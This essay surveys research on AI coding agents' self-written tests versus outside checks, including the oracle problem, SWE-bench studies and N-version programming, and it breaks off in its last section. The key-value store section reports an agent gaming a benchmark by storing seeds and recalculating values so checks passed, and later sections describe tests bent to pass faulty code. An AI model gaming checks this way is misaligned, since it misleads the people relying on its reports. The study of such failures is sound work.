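# When AI agents should check their work against the real world rather than their tests

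## What a test can show and what it assumes

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Agents that write software commonly write tests for it too, which are short programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with those the agent expects. These tests take few resources, and an agent can run them often without taking up anyone's time. But the agent writes both the code and the tests from the same reading of the task. If that reading is wrong, the tests can pass even though the code is wrong, and adding more tests based on the same reading won't fix the problem.

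The alternative is an outside check, whose result depends on something the agent did not produce, such as a running system, an older program or the person who will use the result. Outside checks take time and money, and some can do damage. Agents in every field, including customer service, laboratory research and programming, have to decide when these checks are worth making, but software testers have dealt with this question longest and have the clearest vocabulary for it.

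### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program sends the model a text containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the model sends a final message and control returns to the user.

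In this mechanism, a test run is a command like any other and its output is ordinary text, but in practice that output largely determines whether the agent carries on. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a competing agent, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent adds a "like" button to a website. It reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the button over to the user, who then checks it by hand.

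An agent also uses passing tests to decide when to stop, so an error that no test detects doesn't lead to another round of work. *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of a system that revises code and tests together, describes how the two can settle into an "internally consistent but incomplete state", in which the code passes the tests but both leave out something the project needed.

### Inputs and oracles

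A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which testers call an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the output is correct, but the tester can only know this by learning from somewhere else that 1900 was not a leap year.

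The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable source for a test's expected results. It hardly exists for a program that identifies leap years. For a program that forecasts demand or schedules trains, nobody may know the right answer in advance, and working it out by hand may take more work than writing the program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It observes that nearly four decades of research had made much progress in generating test inputs automatically, but that none of this progress supplied the expected results. An agent can likewise produce a thousand inputs in moments, but it still needs a correct answer for each.

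Barr and colleagues define testing as applying a stimulus to a system and observing the response. A stimulus can be a configuration setting or the contents of a database, and a response can be the time or electric power that a computation took. An oracle *D* is a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli and responses, though it may have no verdict on some of them. They then imagine a perfect oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to *G* (*D* implies *G*), so an unsound oracle lets faulty work through. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*G* implies *D*), and an incomplete oracle raises false alarms.

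When an agent writes its own tests, it also supplies the expected results, and a reader can't tell how good those are just by looking at the test. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. For example, if a test of a leap-year function expects "false" for 1900, the agent may have taken that value from the function's written description. It may instead have relied on what the model learned about calendars in training, which leaves no document to point to, or it may have run its own code and copied the output. A test with a copied output will catch later changes in the code's behaviour, but not a bug that was already there when the agent copied it.

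### Slips and shared misunderstandings

Two sorts of error need separating here, and the leap-year function is enough to show the difference.

Suppose an agent knows the full leap-year rule but leaves the exception for centuries out of its code. Its test expects "false" for 1900, but the code returns "true", so the test fails. This kind of error, where the code does not do what its author meant, is a slip. Self-written tests are good at exposing slips because the agent states its intention twice, once in the code and once in the expected result, and a slip in one makes the two disagree.

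Now suppose the agent takes every fourth year to be a leap year. The code returns "true" for 1900, the test expects "true", and the test passes. Tests for 1800 and 2100 would pass the same way. This is a shared misunderstanding, in which the same wrong reading shapes both the work and its tests, so they agree but are both wrong. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the oracle is unsound, and adding more inputs does not fix it.

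Tests can also miss slips. If an agent writes 40 where it meant 400 in a leap-year function, the function gives the right answer for 1900, 2000 and 2024 but the wrong one for 1800, so three sensible tests pass. More tests of century years would soon include 1800 and expose the error, because the agent's own expected value for that year is correct.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, makes the same distinction between the behaviour a test exercises and the result it expects. Of the stages of work that ended with the agent passing a test it had written itself, only 52.7% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Misread specifications were one of several causes of the failures.

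### An invented example

Repeated testing affects slips in the code and misunderstandings of the task differently. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an agent writes correct code 80% of the time, misunderstands the task 10% of the time, and makes a slip in the code the remaining 10%. The tests it writes catch 90% of slips but no misunderstandings, and correct code always passes.

Of 1,000 pieces of work, then, 800 are correct, 100 rest on a misunderstanding and 100 contain a slip. The first batch of tests catches 90 of the slips, so 910 pieces pass, of which 110 (12.1%) are faulty. A second batch, independent of the first, catches 9 of the 10 remaining slips, so 901 pieces pass, of which 101 (11.2%) are faulty.

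| | Correct | Misunderstood | Slip | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| After one passing batch | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| After two passing batches | 88.8% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 11.2% |
| After any number of batches | at most 88.9% | at most 11.1% | towards 0% | never below 11.1% |

After *n* passing batches, the chance of a fault is (100 + 100 × 0.1ⁿ) / (900 + 100 × 0.1ⁿ). As *n* grows, the number of slips approaches zero and the chance of a fault falls towards 100/900, or 11.1%. It cannot go lower, because the 100 misunderstood pieces pass every time. The chance that a remaining piece rests on a misunderstanding rises from 10% to 11.1%, because the tests remove the pieces with slips.

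A mediocre outside check might catch half of the misunderstandings and none of the slips. Using it after the first batch instead of the second batch would leave 860 pieces, 60 of them (7.0%) faulty.

The example overstates the value of self-written tests by treating the second batch as independent, when an agent that overlooked a case once is rather likely to overlook it again. In other respects it understates their value, since an agent may well notice a misreading when it goes back to the task to write the tests. Real tests also sometimes fail correct code, which can lead an agent to change code that worked.

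The result also depends heavily on the mix of errors. If the same 20% of faulty work consisted of 2% misunderstandings and 18% slips, one passing batch of tests would lower the chance of a fault to 4.5%, and a second would lower it to 2.7%. More self-written tests would be worthwhile for an agent that made this mix of errors on its tasks.

### The key-value store

The misunderstandings so far have been about rules that somebody could look up, but in larger projects the trouble often comes from something nobody wrote down. The best-known recent case involves a key-value store, one of the simplest kinds of database, in which a client stores a value under a key and later uses the key to get the value back.

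In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built Jitskit, a set of cooperating agents that writes key-value stores from scratch and keeps revising them to handle more operations per second. They chose key-value stores partly because correctness looked easy to check. A read must return the bytes the client last wrote under that key, and comparing bytes is trivial.

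An agent revised its key-value store for about twelve rounds without progress on a workload from YCSB, a database benchmark, and then the speed jumped roughly sixfold. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark calculates each value from its key and a small seed, so the agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. The results matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed, and because the store held no values, the entire workload fitted into memory. Real data, such as a customer's address or a photograph, can't be recalculated from a seed, so the store would be useless to anyone who needed to keep such data.

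### Two gaps, and one that can close

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, September 2026) uses the episode to separate six things that people tend to confuse when a test passes. The paper shares several authors with the work on the store.

| Term | Meaning | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (*I*) | What the people entitled to judge the result want from it | Keep whatever data clients supply |
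| Requirements (*R*) | The recorded constraints on acceptable behaviour | Reads return the last value written; maximise speed |
| Assumed environment (*M*) | The conditions that testing imitates or takes for granted | A benchmark with predictable values |
| Real world (*W*) | The conditions of actual use, known and unknown | Clients with arbitrary data |
| Implementation (*P*) | The code and its configuration | The store that keeps only seeds |
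| Evaluator (*E*) | The procedure that accepts or rejects the implementation | The correctness checks and speed measurements |

An agent revises *P* until *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass. People want *P* to satisfy *I* in *W*, but the formula includes neither.

The requirement gap is the difference between what people want (*I*) and what the written requirements contain (*R*). Intent has no official text, because anything that someone writes down becomes part of *R*. The gap can come from omission, as with the store: few people would think to specify that a store must store things, and the paper's own requirements left it out. It can also come from ambiguity, as when "prioritise VIP traffic" means one thing to the network team and another to the billing team, from conflicting requirements, or from people changing their minds.

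The environment gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing (*M*) and those in real use (*W*). Krentsel and colleagues call it the "model gap". Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, notes that "model" here means a representation of the operating conditions, not an AI model. He gives the example of a medical device meant for patients, which a manufacturer cannot adequately test by letting only trained nurses try it.

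Both gaps applied to the store, and closing one would have left the other open. With only an added requirement to keep arbitrary values, the benchmark would still not have distinguished storage from recalculation. Unpredictable benchmark values would have defeated this particular trick but left the requirement unstated. Liu and colleagues recommend using values with hidden randomness, generated afresh for each run, and tests that restart the store or limit its memory, so that it has to hold the data somewhere.

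Two other incidents from the same project each show one of the gaps on its own. In one, the specification gave the store a memory budget of 8 GB but didn't ask for any headroom. The first workable version's index filled the whole budget, so the store took 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. Once Liu and colleagues added a field for headroom to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free. This was a requirement gap that the evaluation happened to expose.

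The other incident involved recorded traffic from Meta's caching system, in which the keys were consecutive or nearly consecutive whole numbers. Stores normally use a hash function to spread keys evenly over the available slots. The agent dropped the hash function and turned each key directly into a slot number, which was fast and entirely correct on that recording. With text keys or widely scattered numbers, different keys would have landed in the same slot, and the store would have returned wrong data without reporting an error. Liu and colleagues note that the shortcut is legitimate if the real deployment will only ever have such dense keys, and that the right response is then to add that fact to the workload description. Whether the code was faulty depended on which keys its future users would have, and running it more often would not have revealed that.

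Krentsel and colleagues also define an evaluation gap, where *E* accepts *P* although *P* violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions. The leap-year function with 40 in place of 400 is an example. If the requirements and the assumed environment are fixed, this gap can in principle be closed. A tester can run all 65,536 pairs of inputs for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, and a formal proof can sometimes cover every case for larger programs. The paper argues that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open and changing world.

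A false acceptance is work that passes its checks but would fail its users under some condition that can arise in real use, whichever gap let it through. The store is an example of what Krentsel and colleagues call reward hacking, because a search for higher scores selected a shortcut that raised the score by exploiting a gap. Human engineers had supplied the initial tests. A shared misunderstanding can cause a false acceptance without any pressure to raise a score. It is closer to what the paper calls hallucination, where an agent works from an invented requirement or an invented fact about its surroundings, such as a business rule that duplicate refund requests should silently disappear. The written requirements don't change, and a false acceptance follows if the evaluator inherits the invention or lacks the checks to detect it. The evaluator is likely to inherit the invention when the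 agent writes it.

Whether an evaluation gap is "closable" depends partly on who writes the tests. If the requirements state the leap-year rule in full and the agent misreads it, the fault is formally an evaluation gap, because the code violates *R*. Someone who reads the rule correctly could close the gap in a minute, but the agent's own tests, written from the misreading, could not close it however long they ran.

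### Kinds of outside check

An almanac would do as an outside check on the leap-year function. Larger work calls for other sources, and six kinds come up repeatedly. An agent can try its work on the live system, under real conditions and with real consequences. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can undo its edits to files but not its actions on remote databases or deployments. A replica, meaning a copy or simulation of the real system, removes most of that danger but reintroduces assumptions. For example, a stand-in for an outside service may not enforce the real service's limit on requests. A reference program that already does the same job can supply an expected result for any input, though Mughal and Bilal add that its value depends on its independence, which is weakest when the same model wrote the versions being compared. Stored records, such as the entries in a company's database after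 a transaction, let a checker compare what an agent reports with what happened. An independent measurement is a fresh reading of the physical thing, taken with a method that doesn't depend on the agent's analysis. Finally, a user can try the result and object to it for reasons that nobody had thought to write down.

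## What happens when a model tests its own code

In principle, a model's own tests catch slips but miss misunderstandings that also shaped the code. In practice, they can also do harm, because models often write tests with wrong expected results, and a model that relies on such a test may break working code. Models that write tests after the code tend to copy the code's behaviour into them, including its faults. In a large comparison, agents that wrote many tests solved about as many problems as agents that wrote few.

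### Wrong tests and right code

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied four models from 2024, the strongest of which were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the scores are outdated, but the experiment isolates the effect of wrong tests unusually well.

Each model read a short programming problem, then wrote a program to solve it and ten tests based on its description. If the program failed any of the tests, the model got feedback and revised it. In one version of the experiment, the model was told only that the program was wrong. In another, it also saw the failing test's input, the expected output and the program's output. The researchers then used the benchmark's hidden tests to check whether the revised program was right. For comparison, they also ran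 the procedure with the benchmark's own, correct tests in place of the model's.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs and 89% of Claude's were correct, but only 59% of GPT-4o's ten-test suites and 57% of Claude's were correct throughout. If the errors had fallen at random, only about a third of the suites would have had none (0.9¹⁰ is 0.35), so the wrong outputs must have been concentrated in certain problems. The models may have misread those problems, or the answers may have been hard to work out by hand. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

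| Share of HumanEval problems solved | First program | After one round, own tests, verdict only | After one round, own tests, details | After one round, correct tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 93.9% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 84.1% |

All four models did worse after a round with their own tests but better after a round with correct ones. They could evidently use feedback, so the problem was the tests they had written.

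Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 164 test suites, 71 contained at least one wrong expected output. By a stricter version of the benchmark's tests, 146 of its first programs were right and 18 were wrong. Even if all 18 wrong programs had faulty suites, at least 53 right programs did too, and a right program always fails a test that expects the wrong answer. So at least about three-quarters of the failures were false alarms. After one round of detailed feedback, the model had 13 fewer right programs by the same strict count. It must have left many of the wrongly rejected programs alone, but it broke enough of them to do worse than if it had never tested.

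In one HumanEval problem, the program must find the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it. GPT-4o solved it on the first attempt. But one of its own tests expected the answer 1 for a list where the right answer was 4. When the program returned 4 and failed the test, the model reinterpreted the problem to fit the test and rewrote the program accordingly.

In Barr and colleagues' terms, this oracle is incomplete because it rejects correct work. Writing more tests did not help. When GPT-4o wrote twenty tests per problem instead of ten, it included harder cases. The share of fully correct suites fell from 59% to 48%, and the share of problems solved after a round of detailed feedback fell from 89.0% to 87.8%.

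The results were better on harder problems for at least one model. On 450 problems from programming competitions, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round of feedback that showed only whether its code passed its own tests. Most of the gain came from problems of medium difficulty, where its score rose from 33.1% to 41.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about a point on the medium problems but lost three on the easy ones, so its overall score went from 55.8% to 55.3%. With detailed feedback, its overall score fell to 49.3% after two rounds. The two smaller models' overall scores also fell.

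Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the first program is right. If a model solves 94% of problems at the first attempt, nearly every program a faulty test could reject is correct. If it solves 10%, a failed test usually points to a real fault, even when the test's expected value is dubious. So as a model gets better at writing code, it also needs to get better at writing tests, or a growing share of its failed tests will be false alarms.

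### Tests that follow the code

The models in those experiments wrote their tests from the problem's description. Agents more often write the code first and then write the tests with that code still in view, which creates a different problem.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing its own faulty program affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks. The researchers kept only programs that gave wrong outputs but passed at least half of the benchmark's tests, and for each problem chose the one that failed the fewest, so the remaining faults were fairly subtle. The same model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation, where the faulty program appeared as its own earlier answer, or in a new one that contained only the task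 description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

Tests written in the continued conversation detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The gap appeared in all five models. Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step or answer a series of questions about its own tests did not close it. The number of tests didn't explain the gap. With the self-questioning method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Untested lines don't explain the gap either, because most of the test suites ran more than 95% of the lines of code.

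Two further results suggest that the expected values were at fault. Tests written from the description alone detected the faulty behaviour more often than the other tests, even though in many cases they triggered it less. The other tests triggered the fault, but their expected values matched the faulty output. When a model already had the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. The models mostly relied on what the program did, even when they had a description of what it should do.

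Even 25% is a poor detection rate. It is low partly because the faults were chosen to be hard, but also because the same model produced both the faults and the tests from the same description. Writing the tests in a fresh conversation keeps the code from influencing them, but the model is still inclined to misread the same parts of the description.

An earlier experiment tested the code's influence more directly. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four older models a piece of Java code with a test assertion, the line that compares a result with its expected value, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Given the whole surrounding class, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions when the code was also correct, but only 39% when the researchers put a bug into the code and left the assertions unchanged. The models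 also relied on meaningful names, such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath", which show what the programmer intended. Without them, a model has little besides the code's behaviour to judge by. Replacing such names for tests and variables with labels like "test0" and "var1" cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by as much as 15 points.

If the code causes the bias, models that never see it should follow the requirement instead. Ma and Eistv (2026) found a modest effect of this kind in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. They rewrote ten real bug fixes from a Java library as plain-language requirements and had five models write test oracles from these alone. For four of the five models, the oracles matched the requirement more often than they matched the actual program, but only by about two to three percentage points (88.9% against 85.9% for the best model). The study is no more than a pilot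 because it covers only ten bugs from one library.

### Fault-enforcing tests

A test that copies a fault does more damage if the project keeps the test. Developers rerun a project's regression tests after every change to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. If one of these tests copies an old fault, it will fail when somebody fixes the fault.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call these fault-enforcing tests and measure how often a model writes them. They started from 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They treated the merged code as correct and introduced 60,780 small faults in and around the changed functions, for example by reversing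 a comparison or altering a constant. They kept the roughly 17,500 faults that the project's existing tests missed but that a model, shown the correct and faulty versions, could expose with a test within eight attempts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the difference between the two. It had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed. Each test fell into one of four classes, depending on its results on the faulty and the correct code.

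| Class of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

One of the faults in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test made that call and expected the error, so it passed. It would have failed once someone fixed the check, and that person would then have had to work out whether the new code or the old test was wrong.

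The procedure for accepting tests largely explains these figures. Tools that generate regression tests commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code is faulty, a fault-revealing test fails by definition, so the tool discards the test or has the model revise it until it passes. The remaining tests are all either weak or fault-enforcing. Charoosaei and colleagues found revealing tests only because they departed from this rule and kept the tests that still failed after six turns. Under the usual rule they would have found none, and by their counts 21% of the accepted tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would have been fault-enforcing. An agent applies the same rule when it edits a failing test until it passes.

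Discarding failing tests does save developers time. Among the tests that failed on the faulty code, invalid ones outnumbered those that revealed a fault by six to one in SciPy and about eight to one in the other two projects, so a developer who investigated every failure would spend most of the time on bad tests. Charoosaei and colleagues nevertheless recommend that tools report these failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, and on whether a specification or some other source besides the code can quickly settle whether the test or the code is wrong.

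The researchers checked whether fault-enforcing tests disappear over time by putting each fault back into later versions of the project, through up to 49 further pull requests, and rerunning the test. Depending on the project, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. Tests written by the projects' developers eventually exposed 36% of the enforced faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

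The persistence is less surprising than the percentages make it look, because a test that compares a function's output with a fixed value keeps giving the same result as long as the function stays the same, and the simulation had no users to report the fault. The simulation does show that ordinary development work seldom removes such tests by accident.

The faults were artificial, and many of the ones the tests revealed were obvious mistakes that a programmer would rarely make. The pull requests also varied so much that the share of enforcing tests in SciPy could plausibly be between 8% and 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it was not told what each change was for. A stronger model with a good description might notice more of the faults, but it might also be better at making the test pass, which is the task the tool gives it. Nobody has yet measured which effect would be larger.

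Some evidence comes from agents' real work, though it concerns weak tests more than enforcing ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,259 changes that coding agents submitted to make software faster. Only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers re-ran 30 of the changes that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 either showed no significant gain or made things worse. The accompanying tests could not have distinguished the two groups, and nearly half of the 30 changes altered the software's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover.

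### SWE-bench Verified

Whether bad tests matter depends on what agents do with them, so the agents' finished work is useful evidence. Many studies of coding agents, including several relevant to self-written tests, use a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified.

The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a real bug report or feature request from GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and a copy of the code from before the developers resolved the issue. The agent has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. It solves the task if the patched code passes hidden tests, which include both tests that failed on the old code and tests that already passed.

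*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that two groups examined the original benchmark and found that, in a large fraction of the solved tasks, either the solution had leaked to the agent or the hidden tests were too weak to distinguish right patches from wrong ones. Without those tasks, the success rates fell by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human developers screened in an effort led by OpenAI, is cleaner. But a "solved" task still means only that the patch passed the hidden tests, and project maintainers would reject some of those patches.

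The agent neither writes nor sees the hidden tests, so to the agent they are an outside check. This makes the benchmark a reasonable way to study whether an agent's own tests lead to better work.

### More tests or fewer

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified. All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a program that gives a model a command line and little else. Its standard instructions recommend testing edge cases and leave the rest to the model. Six models attempted all 500 tasks under these instructions, and their testing habits differed greatly.

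| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 12 of the 500 tasks and came within three points of the leader. It may have tested the other 488 patches in other ways, because the count covers only new test files, and an agent can also run the project's existing tests or try out a function with a single command. The models also differ in many other ways, and a stronger model may need fewer test files, so the table doesn't show that test files are useless. Agents that wrote test files ran them more often on tasks they failed to solve (6.5 times on average, against 4.8 on tasks they solved), but a difficult task gives an agent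 more reason to keep testing, so this comparison doesn't settle whether test files help.

The researchers therefore changed the instructions and ran all 500 tasks again. They told two models that had left many tasks without test files to write at least one, and told two that had nearly always written test files not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where its habit changed as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input text processed |
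|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant, and they were inconsistent across models. Gemini did slightly worse when told to write more tests, while Kimi and DeepSeek did slightly worse when told to write none. The changes in how much text the models processed and produced were much clearer. GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more output without solving more tasks, while Kimi processed half as much text and solved 13 fewer.

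These results don't rule out that the tests helped. The interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 32 tasks to a gain of 6, and for someone who depends on the software, avoiding a loss of 32 tasks in 500 would be well worth the extra computation. DeepSeek's results also hint that tests helped. On the 373 tasks where it wrote tests only in the first round, it lost 49 solutions in the second and gained 28. Some of that loss was to be expected, because in the first round DeepSeek solved 63% of the tasks where it wrote tests and 40% of those where it didn't, and a group of tasks that happened to go well once tends to go a little less well the next time. On the few tasks where it wrote no tests in either round, it gained 11 solutions and lost 3.

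GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but some of the tasks it solved did. With the new instruction, it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. The tests may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, as wrong tests did in the HumanEval experiments. But each model attempted each task only once under each instruction, and models often give different answers to the same question, so chance could have produced all of these changes. A second run with the original instructions would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

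So much testing may have made so little difference because agents told not to write test files found out the same things in other ways. Or these models may have made few slips for the tests to catch, and failed mostly by misreading the report or overlooking a case, mistakes their own tests would share. The study didn't sort the failures by cause, so we can't tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly right. The second fits the result from the FeatureArc benchmark, where barely half of the work that passed an agent's own tests also passed the hidden ones.

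### Tests as a way of observing a program

A third explanation is that many of these files were not really tests. Chen and colleagues examined the ones written by the five models other than GPT-5.2 and counted 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. A print statement displays a result without comparing it with anything. Depending on the model, between 70% and 78% of the prints showed concrete values, such as what a function returned.

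A file of print statements runs the code on chosen inputs but doesn't check the results, so the agent has to read the output and judge whether it looks right. Unlike with an assertion, the agent doesn't have to choose an expected value before seeing how the program behaves, so a wrong guess can't automatically fail correct code. The output may also show something the agent hadn't thought to check. But the agent judges the output by its own understanding of the task. If it wrongly believes that every fourth year is a leap year, it will accept "true" for 1900.

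Chen, Tao and colleagues had tried something similar with the 2024 models. They ran each program on the test inputs and showed the model how the variables changed from step to step, without giving it the expected outputs or telling it whether the program had passed. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval rose from 92.1% to 93.3%, whereas detailed feedback from its own tests had lowered it to 89.0%. In the problem about the last number smaller than its predecessor, the model read the steps and kept its correct program. All four models improved on the competition problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 55.8% to 57.1%. The gains were small and Llama 3's score fell on one of the benchmarks, but leaving out the expected outputs, the unreliable part of the tests, prevented most of the harm.

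Observation can also give the agent information beyond its own reading of the task. Most of the code in a SWE-bench project existed before the agent started work, so when the agent prints what an unfamiliar function returns, or triggers the reported bug before changing anything, it is observing a program it didn't write. This limited outside check can correct a false belief about how the existing software behaves, but not one about what the users want.

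*SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that writes several tests to reproduce the reported bug, then uses what happens when they run to diagnose the cause. Averaged over several models, it solved 75.7% of SWE-bench Verified, two points more than mini-SWE-agent, at a cost of $0.43 per task instead of $0.23. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks involve longer changes across several files, it beat two simpler agents by 8 to 9 points, and the extra cost was proportionally smaller ($0.64, against $0.52 for mini-SWE-agent). Running tests to diagnose a bug seems more worth the extra cost when the cause is hard to find.

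The tests that agents submit with finished work look quite different from these temporary files. Presumably agents throw away most of their exploratory scripts before they submit anything. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files from pull requests by agents and by human developers. About 85% of the agents' assertions were "strong", meaning they checked a specific value or condition, compared with 88% of the humans'. The agents' files covered a wider variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and zeros. But the comparison was based on the form of the assertions, not on whether they were right, so the SciPy test that expected an error from an ordinary call would have counted as strong.

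### Later models

All six models in the comparison of testing habits date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on newer ones. The closest evidence suggests that models are getting better at writing tests. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing as a separate task, the better models write fewer tests, aim them at specific gaps and catch more of the faults planted in the code.

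Whether better tests lead to better work depends on the model and the task. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their patches against tests that a separate run of the same model had written without seeing the patch. With the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 61.2% to 57.3%, much as self-written tests had worsened the results of 2024 models. With GPT-5.6, it raised the share from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 improved only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Tao and colleagues suggest that each set of generated tests focused on one behaviour, while a typical Pro task requires several, so a patch could pass the tests without completing the task.

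## Whether a second, separate checker finds the missed faults

An agent bases its tests on the same reading of the task as its work, so the tests can miss faults that come from a misreading. An obvious remedy is a fresh-context checker, a second agent that checks the work without having seen the first agent's reasoning or tests. This takes more work than self-testing, but it doesn't need a live system, new measurements or users. If such a checker found nearly all the faults that self-written tests miss, an agent would rarely need to check its work against the real world.

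A separate checker is more likely to find the faults an agent missed if the two tend to make mistakes in different places. In the 1980s, software engineers argued about whether people working separately do so.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some advocates also wanted to test the versions against each other, by running two of them on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed.

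Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million test cases. A version counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from that program's.

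Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. At least three versions failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

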